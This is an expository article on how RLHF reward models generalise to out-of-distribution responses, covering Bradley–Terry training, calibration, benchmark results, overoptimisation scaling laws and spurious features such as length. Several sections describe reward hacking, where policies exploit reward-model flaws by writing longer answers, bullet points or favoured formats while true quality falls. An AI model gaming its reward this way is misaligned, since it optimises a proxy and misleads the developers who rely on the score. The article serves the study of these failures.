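# How reward models generalise to out-of-distribution responses, and how structural priors can help

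## What a reward model is and when a response is out of distribution

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. After training on a limited number of these judgements, a reward model can score any text. Developers then use the scores to train a second language model, the policy, to write responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

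*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an approach in which a reward model learns from the user what to achieve, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to achieve it. The approach assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and the paper lists poor performance outside the training distribution among the known weaknesses of machine learning that bear on this assumption. This weakness matters in practice because most of the responses a reward model scores are ones no annotator has seen.

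### From comparisons to a score

The training data are comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses to it and picks one; the chosen response is $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$. The developer starts from an existing language model, which computes a long vector of numbers, a hidden representation, as it reads a text. The vector at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) reflects the prompt and response together. Ordinarily the language model uses it to predict the next token. The developer puts a linear head there instead, a list of weights $u$ with one weight for each entry of the vector, and takes the weighted sum as the reward:

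$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the default design. Training usually updates the language model as well as the head, so the features and the weights on them both change.

To connect scores with choices, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $i$'s share of their combined strength. If the reward is the logarithm of the strength, the probability depends only on the difference between two rewards:

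$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the average of the following loss over all comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the loss would have been 1.31. Each comparison pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of one minus the predicted probability. That strength is 0.27 here and falls below 0.01 once the difference reaches 5, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely affect it.

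Adding 5 to both rewards makes them 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. Scores of 3 for an answer to a cooking question and 2 for an answer to a legal question don't show that the cooking answer is better.

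Training determines only the differences between scores, and only for the kinds of response that annotators compared. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical prompt, where the annotator picks the more cautious one over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the annotator cared about caution or brevity, or which of two long answers they would choose. Many comparisons together narrow this down, but the score for a response unlike any of those compared is an extrapolation.

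### Accuracy and calibration

Researchers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, which are comparisons kept out of training. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the fraction of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

Calibration, unlike accuracy, takes the size of the gap into account. It measures how closely the predicted probabilities match the rate of correct predictions. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) use the expected calibration error, a standard measure from classification. The confidence in a pair is the larger of the two preference probabilities.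 They sort the pairs into ten equal bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs. Suppose 60 pairs fall in one bin with an average confidence of 0.65, and 39 of them are right. Accuracy is also 0.65, so that bin adds nothing to the error. If the other 40 pairs fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and only 32 are right, the difference is 0.15, and the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

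One of the two measures can change while the other stays the same. Multiplying every reward by three leaves the ranking, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it raises the probability for the pair above from 0.73 to 0.95. This doesn't matter for uses that need only the ranking, but it does for reinforcement learning, which weighs rewards by their size. Both measures are also averages over a particular set of pairs, so a reward model can have a good average and still make a large error on a rare kind of response.

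### Where new responses come from

The simplest use of a reward model is scoring another model's output. A developer trains the reward model on comparisons of responses from last year's systems, then uses it to grade a new system's responses or to check answers as users receive them. The new system may format its answers differently or make mistakes that the old ones did not.

Best-of-n sampling is a widely used method that draws n candidate responses from a language model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest predicted reward (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which is used to select the response, from the true reward, which the developer cares about but cannot observe directly. Errors that overrate a response do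 the most damage, because they make it more likely to be selected. Larger samples are also more likely to include unusual responses. A kind of response that the language model writes once in a thousand attempts appears in 1.6% of samples of 16 and in 63% of samples of 1,000. If the reward model overrates that kind of response, best-of-n sampling will eventually find it.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the usual form, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving, and the best policy under this objective has a closed form, which Zhao derives:

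$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential in its reward. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reward model scores the same one-in-a-thousand kind of response 7 points above everything else, the probability of that kind of response rises to about 52%. A larger $\beta$ would limit this increase, but it would also limit real improvements. Overoptimisation means pushing this process, or best-of-n sampling, until true quality levels off or falls.

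### Kinds of shift

A response is out of distribution when responses of its kind were rare or absent in the comparisons used to train the reward model. This can happen in several ways, which may not be equally harmful.

Distribution shift can occur in the prompts or in the responses. LeVine and colleagues separate the two cases by taking English texts with English summaries and translating either the texts or the summaries into French. Translating the texts produces a prompt shift, in which the reward model scores English summaries of French texts. Translating the summaries produces a response shift. In practice, the most common response shift occurs when a new language model answers the old prompts.

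Razin and colleagues distinguish token-level shifts from domain shifts. In a token-level shift, the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. To create one, they take responses from the test set of UltraFeedback, a collection of chat comparisons, and have a language model paraphrase them or translate them into French or Spanish. In a domain shift, the task itself changes, as when a reward model trained on chat has to rank solutions to mathematics problems. The two distinctions overlap, so a translated summary is both a response shift and a token-level shift. Whether a shift counts as token-level or domain also depends on the training set. Razin and colleagues treat the mathematics portion of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, as a domain shift for models trained on chat and as a token-level shift for models trained on other mathematics problems.

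Optimising the policy against the reward model also causes a distribution shift. In Zhao's example, annotators often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, and the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, until they are longer than any in the comparisons. The reward model's mistakes help determine how the responses shift, which isn't true when the shift comes from a change of language or subject. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) presents a theory of RLHF with a separate term for this mismatch between the reward model's training data and what the policy writes. Collecting comparisons closer to the policy's output reduces the term.

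Experiments often mix several kinds of shift. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train on one dataset of helpfulness comparisons and test on another, where the prompts, response style and annotator instructions may all differ. That resembles real deployment, but it makes a low score harder to interpret, because the reward model may have extrapolated badly or the second group of annotators may have wanted something else. Even a controlled test assumes that the original label is still correct after the text is changed. In another experiment, LeVine and colleagues insert, delete or replace words at random, and they concede that when many words are changed, it is unclear whether the preferred summary is still better.

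### Structural priors

One remedy for unreliable extrapolation is to collect more comparisons, and another is to build in an assumption about what a good reward looks like. A structural prior is a restriction or preference, fixed before the reward model is fitted to the comparisons, on what the reward may depend on or how it is computed. It is a kind of inductive bias, which the thesis *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) defines, following earlier work, as an assumption that favours one solution over another independently of the observed data. Such assumptions often make a model less flexible but reduce the number of examples it needs.

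Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which rule solutions out, from soft biases, which only disfavour them. For example, when fitting a curve through points, one can forbid any polynomial above the second order, or allow a high order and penalise the higher terms more heavily. The second option can still fit a higher-order pattern if the data contain one. Wilson thinks hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because a restricted model cannot represent some patterns however much data it gets.

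For reward models the proposals take four main forms:

- The way the reward is read out. A linear head on a hidden representation is one choice, and a scaled log-probability ratio between two language models is another.
- Protection of pretrained features. Le and colleagues, for instance, add a penalty when the hidden representations drift from those of the original language model.
- A restricted feature set. The reward may depend only on a few named qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, which a simple formula combines. Rubrics, lists of written criteria that a judge model checks one at a time, belong here too.
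- An invariance constraint. Training penalises the reward for changing when only a shortcut changes, a shortcut being a feature such as length that predicts preference in the training data without causing it.

A bound that Wilson discusses shows what a prior can buy. Give every candidate reward function $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$ before seeing any data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rate $R(h)$ at which $h$ misranks pairs exceeds the rate $\hat{R}(h)$ observed on $n$ independent training comparisons by no more than a known margin:

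$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.06 for a function with prior weight $2^{-100}$ and 0.19 for one with weight $2^{-1000}$. The same data therefore give a tighter guarantee when the prior puts more weight on functions that turn out to fit well.

But the guarantee covers only new comparisons from the same distribution. Zhao writes the error on a new distribution as the error on the old one plus a separate term for the change in distribution, which the bound does not limit. A prior reduces that term only if the features it makes the reward depend on still predict preference on the new distribution. For example, a reward that depends only on length would be very simple but no more reliable on longer answers.

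A reward model built without explicit structure still needs a bias towards some generalisations over others. If the chosen response in every training pair is both longer and more accurate, a reward for length and a reward for accuracy fit the data equally well, so something other than the data must determine which one the model learns. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the general argument to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and cautions that at least one generalisation consistent with the data gets every new case wrong. The need for some bias therefore does not justify any particular bias.

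The architecture and training procedure of an unrestricted neural network determine which function it learns among those that fit the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary networks tend to fit their data with relatively simple functions, and attributes this largely to a standard component, the ReLU activation function. It lists shortcut learning among the cases where this tendency does harm, and cites the theorem that no inductive bias is useful for every problem.

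Zhao gives a matching impossibility result for shifted data. Two groups of annotators might agree about every chat response but disagree about code, with one wanting long comments and the other none. If the training comparisons contain only chat, both groups supply identical data. Any training method, with or without a structural prior, then produces the same reward model for both groups, and that model must be wrong about code for at least one of them.

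## How much accuracy reward models lose on unfamiliar responses

The loss depends on the kind of shift. Translating the responses into another language lowers accuracy by several points. A complete change of task can have surprisingly little effect, but accuracy can fall to chance or below on tests that separate good answers from the features that usually accompany them.

### Translated summaries

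LeVine and colleagues ran their translation test on a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, that had trained on English summaries. They used French, Spanish and German in turn and averaged the results:

| Source text (prompt) | Summary (response) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
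| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so translating the responses removed about 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Translating the prompts removed about 9%.

The small effect of unfamiliar prompts may reflect a weakness in the reward model. When LeVine and colleagues changed words at random instead of translating, accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the prompts were completely random. One possible explanation is that the model judges a summary mostly on its own, without checking it against the text.

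Random words in the summaries had a larger effect, which depended on how many words were changed. With a few changed words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changed words, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original summaries. Results for the translated summaries were similar to those for summaries with about 15% of their words changed. Calibration is therefore worst for responses that still look fairly normal, as most responses from a new language model probably do.

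A developer might hope to detect such responses and distrust their scores. LeVine and colleagues tried an energy score, a standard measure from classification, which here combines the two rewards in a pair:

$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

The energy score separated translated summaries from English ones only moderately well. Given one pair of each kind, it ordered them correctly 73% of the time. A threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified about 71% of the other. This weak result is not surprising, because the score depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary for each prompt.

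### New tasks

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested a much wider range of shifts. They assembled 69 pairs of datasets, fine-tuned a reward model on the source dataset of each pair, and measured its accuracy on the target. The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, an early open-weight language model from Meta.

Clymer and colleagues classify most of the shifts as extreme, such as those from code to history, from easy problems to hard ones, and from English to Spanish. The rest are probing shifts, which test for a particular mistake. In one, the preferred response is always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data. In another, the prompt forbids something but mentions a reward for doing it anyway, such as $100 for answering in capital letters.

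The reward models did well on many extreme shifts. After training only on Python programming problems, LLaMA-30B reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history. Clymer and colleagues report that this was 87% of the accuracy the same model reaches after training on the target task itself. When the shift was from ordinary Python to a version with altered syntax, the model reached 96% of the corresponding accuracy.

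Reward models did much worse on probing shifts. Those trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient response higher when the prompt offered $100 for it. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones.

Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark, nine extreme and six probing, and compared seven ways of adapting the language model. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which uses a direction in the model's hidden representations to separate good responses from bad ones. It still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. Standard fine-tuning did worse on average, although its in-distribution accuracy was higher (94% against 86%). Clymer and colleagues chose these shifts partly because standard fine-tuning failed on them, so 6 in 15 should not be read as the failure rate for shifts in general.

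Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, partly explains both the successes and the failures. Clymer and colleagues built a baseline that always picks the response with the lower perplexity and needs no training on comparisons. Across the 69 shifts, the trained reward models' accuracy correlated strongly with the baseline's (r = 0.7). The reward models matched the baseline's choice on 70% of the target examples and the correct label on only 66%.

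A bias towards probable text helps a reward model when wrong answers are improbable. The correct answer to a history question is usually more probable than an incorrect one, so a model with this bias can generalise from code to history without learning what following an instruction means in general. The bias hurts on many probing shifts, where the wrong response is more typical of internet text because people online repeat common misconceptions and take the $100.

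The source of the bias is less clear. If the reward models had learned low perplexity as a shortcut, they should rely on it most after training on data where it predicted the preferred response well. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind (r = 0.2). They suggest instead that fine-tuning more easily picks up features common in the pretraining data, but they call their evidence for this weak too. Larger models didn't remove the problem. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, accuracy improved with size on the extreme shifts but not on the probing ones, and the larger models' mistakes overlapped more with those of the baseline.

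### Newer benchmarks

By early 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this accuracy remains after a token-level shift. It altered RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. Some imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and faulty speech recognition. Others are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of the text, or adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one.

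The clearest result came from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong solution puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score came from the format. The alterations also changed how the reward models ranked. Of the seven conventional models tested, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place in 18 of the 28 alterations.

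Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own in the standard way, on open-ended conversations, and averaged its results over all the alterations:

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Accuracy after alteration | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

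The last column better reflects ordinary use, since few users surround their questions with quotation marks. The larger losses matter more when a policy is trained against the reward model, because training may lead the policy to equally odd changes that raise its score. Some alterations also changed the rewards drastically without changing many rankings. Accuracy doesn't measure these shifts, but they could make reinforcement learning unstable.

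*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) changed the content of the test as well as its wording. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and 20 language models supplied most of the responses. The benchmark therefore combines a prompt shift with a response shift. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

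The best reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers but 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

Unfamiliar content doesn't account for all of that gap. A reward model that got each two-way comparison right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pick the correct response out of four only 86% of the time. The tasks are also harder. But Malik and colleagues found some evidence that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for outside reward models than for the team's own.

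*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) kept the responses fixed and varied what the user wanted. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses to one request, written in different styles. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four. For example, one item has four definitions of armed robbery, and one of its prompts requests a precise legal definition while another requests an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. This is a prompt shift towards explicit demands on style. Two paraphrases of each prompt add a token-level shift.

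A reward model that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs here, because every pair appears twice with opposite correct answers, and exactly 25% when choosing the best of four. The highest scores among 24 reward models were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on the choice of four, so reward models do adjust to the prompt, but not reliably. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the highest pairwise score, picked the right response out of four in 49.2% of cases, compared with an average of 78.4% on RewardBench 2. That difference is consistent with the suspicion from the summarisation experiments that reward models judge a response largely by its general quality.

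Rankings also changed with the wording of the prompt. The same Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three versions of a prompt in 58% of cases. When Zhou and Li asked the language model Qwen3-235B to write out a full ranking, it was about as accurate, but its ranking stayed the same in only 16% of cases.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses in *RMGAP*, and two researchers checked a random fifth of the items by hand. Some errors may reflect small differences in style between responses more than poor extrapolation. For example, conventional reward models were least accurate on mathematics and code, where correct solutions can't vary much in style. Language models used as judges generally did worst on writing tasks, which had the longest responses.

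### Responses found by optimisation

Optimisation searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, rather than using a fixed set as a benchmark does. Measuring the harm this does requires the true reward of the responses it finds, which is expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people.

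Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true reward. They labelled pairs of the policy's own responses with this model, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward. Because the proxy had trained on the policy's own responses, the distribution shift came entirely from optimisation.

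At first both rewards rose. With further optimisation the proxy reward continued to rise, while the gold reward levelled off and then fell.

Gao and colleagues compared degrees of optimisation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. It is calculated by dividing each response's probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the original, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results over the optimised policy's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

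Best-of-n sampling has a simple formula for it. Order all possible responses by reward and let $u$ be the fraction that score no higher than a given one. For an ordinary response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ responses it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so selection makes a response at position $u$ that many times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm gives

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

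The divergence is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and 4.55 nats at $n = 256$. It grows slowly because each doubling of $n$ adds at most 0.69 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Many papers had assumed it was exact. Suppose a language model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" has the higher reward. Best-of-n sampling can at most double the probability of "yes", so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the same one rarely occurs twice among the $n$ samples, which is usually true of long answers but not of one-word answers.

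Gao and colleagues found that two short equations fit the gold reward $R$ well. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the eventual loss, and their values differ between the two methods. Under the first equation, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For example, if the peak comes at 2 nats, all the gain is gone by 8 nats. Gao and colleagues chose this equation using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

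Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so their gold reward fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. A penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

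The fall in gold reward suggests that the proxy fails out of distribution. If the proxy were equal to the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for high proxy reward would select partly for noise, but the gold reward would never fall. With equal variances, it would rise by half a point for each extra point of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality. They did not test this explanation directly, and a less regular kind of noise could also cause a decline.

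The same pattern appears in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning equation fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and examined the role of data more closely. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy, for $n$ up to 8,192.

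The peak rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fitted much worse. The result held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues had derived this shape from a simple model in which the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain cannot exceed

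$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 24%. The limit also implies that a developer should allow more divergence only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

In this simple model, the comparisons contain no information about responses outside them. The experiments tested on new prompts, so all of the measured gain came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through $p$. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. It still suggests that ordinary reward models gain little robustness from more comparisons of the same kind.

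### What pairwise accuracy misses

A reward model can rank almost all pairs of responses correctly and still fail under optimisation. Suppose its only mistake is to overrate a kind of bad response that the policy produces once in a thousand attempts. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so accuracy is about 99.8%, yet best-of-$n$ sampling with a large enough $n$ will usually return one of these bad responses.

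Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-$n$ performance well when $n$ is small. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each question in seven standard tests of language models. The average result had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. But best-of-16 sampling produces a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats from the original policy, so this is a mild test of how reward models handle unfamiliar responses.

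The results were different in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies with similar averages, around 60.

The match between reward model and policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of fine-tuned models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. For this reason, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the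 reward model itself.

Other benchmarks are worse at predicting the results a reward model will produce. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on a benchmark with how they rank by those results. For its own benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with PPO. For two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

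*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better policy on Arena-Hard, a test built from difficult user questions. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. Policies trained against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

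In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judge models, which write out an assessment of two responses before choosing one. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% vs 74.7%, 87.9% vs 88.5%, and 65.2% vs 65.1%). Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

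Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare the judges' reasoning for each correct verdict with a reference explanation. On the first benchmark, RRM-32B gave reasons that missed the point in 59% of its correct verdicts, against 40% for Qwen3-14B, and the gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks. In one illustration, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason.

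The comparison covers only two judges, and Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations. A judge's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict. But the proposed mechanism is plausible, because a policy trained against a judge that rewards bullet points will learn to write them. The problem does not show up in pairwise accuracy as long as the sympathetic reply is also the one with bullet points.

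## Why reward models learn features that fail on other data

When chosen responses tend to be both more accurate and longer than rejected ones, training can produce a reward that depends partly on length. This does little harm until the reward model scores responses in which length and accuracy are no longer correlated.

### Two features that usually agree

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, quality and length, and annotators care only about quality. For each pair of responses, take the difference in quality and the difference in length. Both differences follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and in the training data their correlation is 0.95. Their covariance matrix is

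$$\Sigma_{\text{train}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.95, the variance along the direction in which quality and length rise together, and 0.05, the variance along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. The comparisons therefore contain plenty of evidence about the sum of the two weights but very little about how that sum is split between quality and length. A reward with a weight of 0.4 on quality and 0 on length predicts nearly the same choices as one with 0.2 on each.

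With a linear reward, Bradley–Terry training is logistic regression on these differences. When the reward differences are small, the weights fitted to $n$ comparisons have a covariance of about $4\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}/n$. The variance of the predicted reward difference, averaged over test pairs, is then

$$\frac{4}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)$$

The trace is 2 for new pairs from the training distribution. It rises to 20.5 if quality and length are independent in the test pairs, and to 39 if their correlation is −0.95, meaning longer responses are usually worse. Almost all of the 39 comes from one term, 1.95/0.05, because the test pairs now vary mostly along the direction that the training data hardly covered.

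*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. Bradley–Terry training is maximum likelihood estimation, and its excess loss on the test distribution is roughly proportional to the same kind of trace divided by $n$. In the worst case, no other method using the same data can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that people judge training and test pairs in the same way and that the model can represent their true preferences.

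A structural prior avoids this limit by changing what the model can represent. If the developer rules out length in advance, training only has to estimate the weight on quality, and the trace is 1 for all three test distributions. However, the model would stay wrong if annotators did care about length.

Training pairs in which quality and length are independent also help. If they made up a tenth of the training data, the trace for test pairs of the same kind would fall from 20.5 to 7.4. Getting the same reduction by collecting more of the original comparisons would take nearly three times as many pairs.

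Held-out accuracy can't reveal the problem, because held-out pairs from the same source have the same correlation. The table shows how often two faulty rewards rank a pair in the correct order of quality:

| Correlation in test pairs | Trace | Equal weights on quality and length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 0 | 20.5 | 75% | 50% |
| −0.95 | 39 | 55% | 10% |

In practice the difference is even harder to see, because annotators make mistakes. If a quarter of the labels were reversed at random, a perfect reward model would have a held-out accuracy of 75% and the one with equal weights would have 72.5%. A developer who measured 72.5% wouldn't know that 75% was possible, and using a larger held-out set would only make the 72.5% estimate more precise.

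### Errors that more comparisons do not remove

More data reduces the uncertainty in this example. With about 20 times as many comparisons, predictions at a correlation of −0.95 would be as precise as predictions on familiar pairs were with the original data. But the example assumes that the model can measure quality exactly, and a language model's hidden representation probably tracks length much better than quality.

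Suppose the quality feature contains a random error with a tenth of the variance of true quality. Even with unlimited comparisons from annotators who care only about quality, the best fit gives length almost as much weight as the quality feature (0.48 against 0.49, if the true weight on quality is 1). Length gets this weight because it helps correct the errors in the quality feature, which improves predictions as long as length and quality stay correlated.

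Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this kind of persistent error. They use a linear approximation that holds when reward differences are small. In the notation above, the fitted weights are

$$w = 2\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in features between the chosen and the rejected response. A shortcut can gain weight because chosen responses have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a feature that matters. Moya and colleagues prove that either condition generally leaves some weight on the shortcut, however large the dataset.

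However, length gets no weight if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge by quality alone, and the reward model measures quality exactly, because the two effects then cancel. But a small change in the average length difference can give length a substantial weight. For example, with a true weight of 0.4 on quality, the chosen response is on average 0.20 better and 0.19 longer than the rejected one, and the fitted weights are 0.4 on quality and 0 on length. If the chosen response were 0.20 longer instead, both weights would be about 0.2.

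Moya and colleagues also ran experiments outside the range of the approximation. They trained a language model to choose between hotels whose value depended on price, distance and rating. In the training data, irrelevant attributes such as lobby size and number of employees correlated with value. Accuracy was 92% on new pairs of the same kind, 74% when they removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the training set grew.

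The researchers built these correlations into their data, but human comparisons contain similar ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of people's choices. Some of these features also carry real information about what people want, so removing them can lower accuracy.

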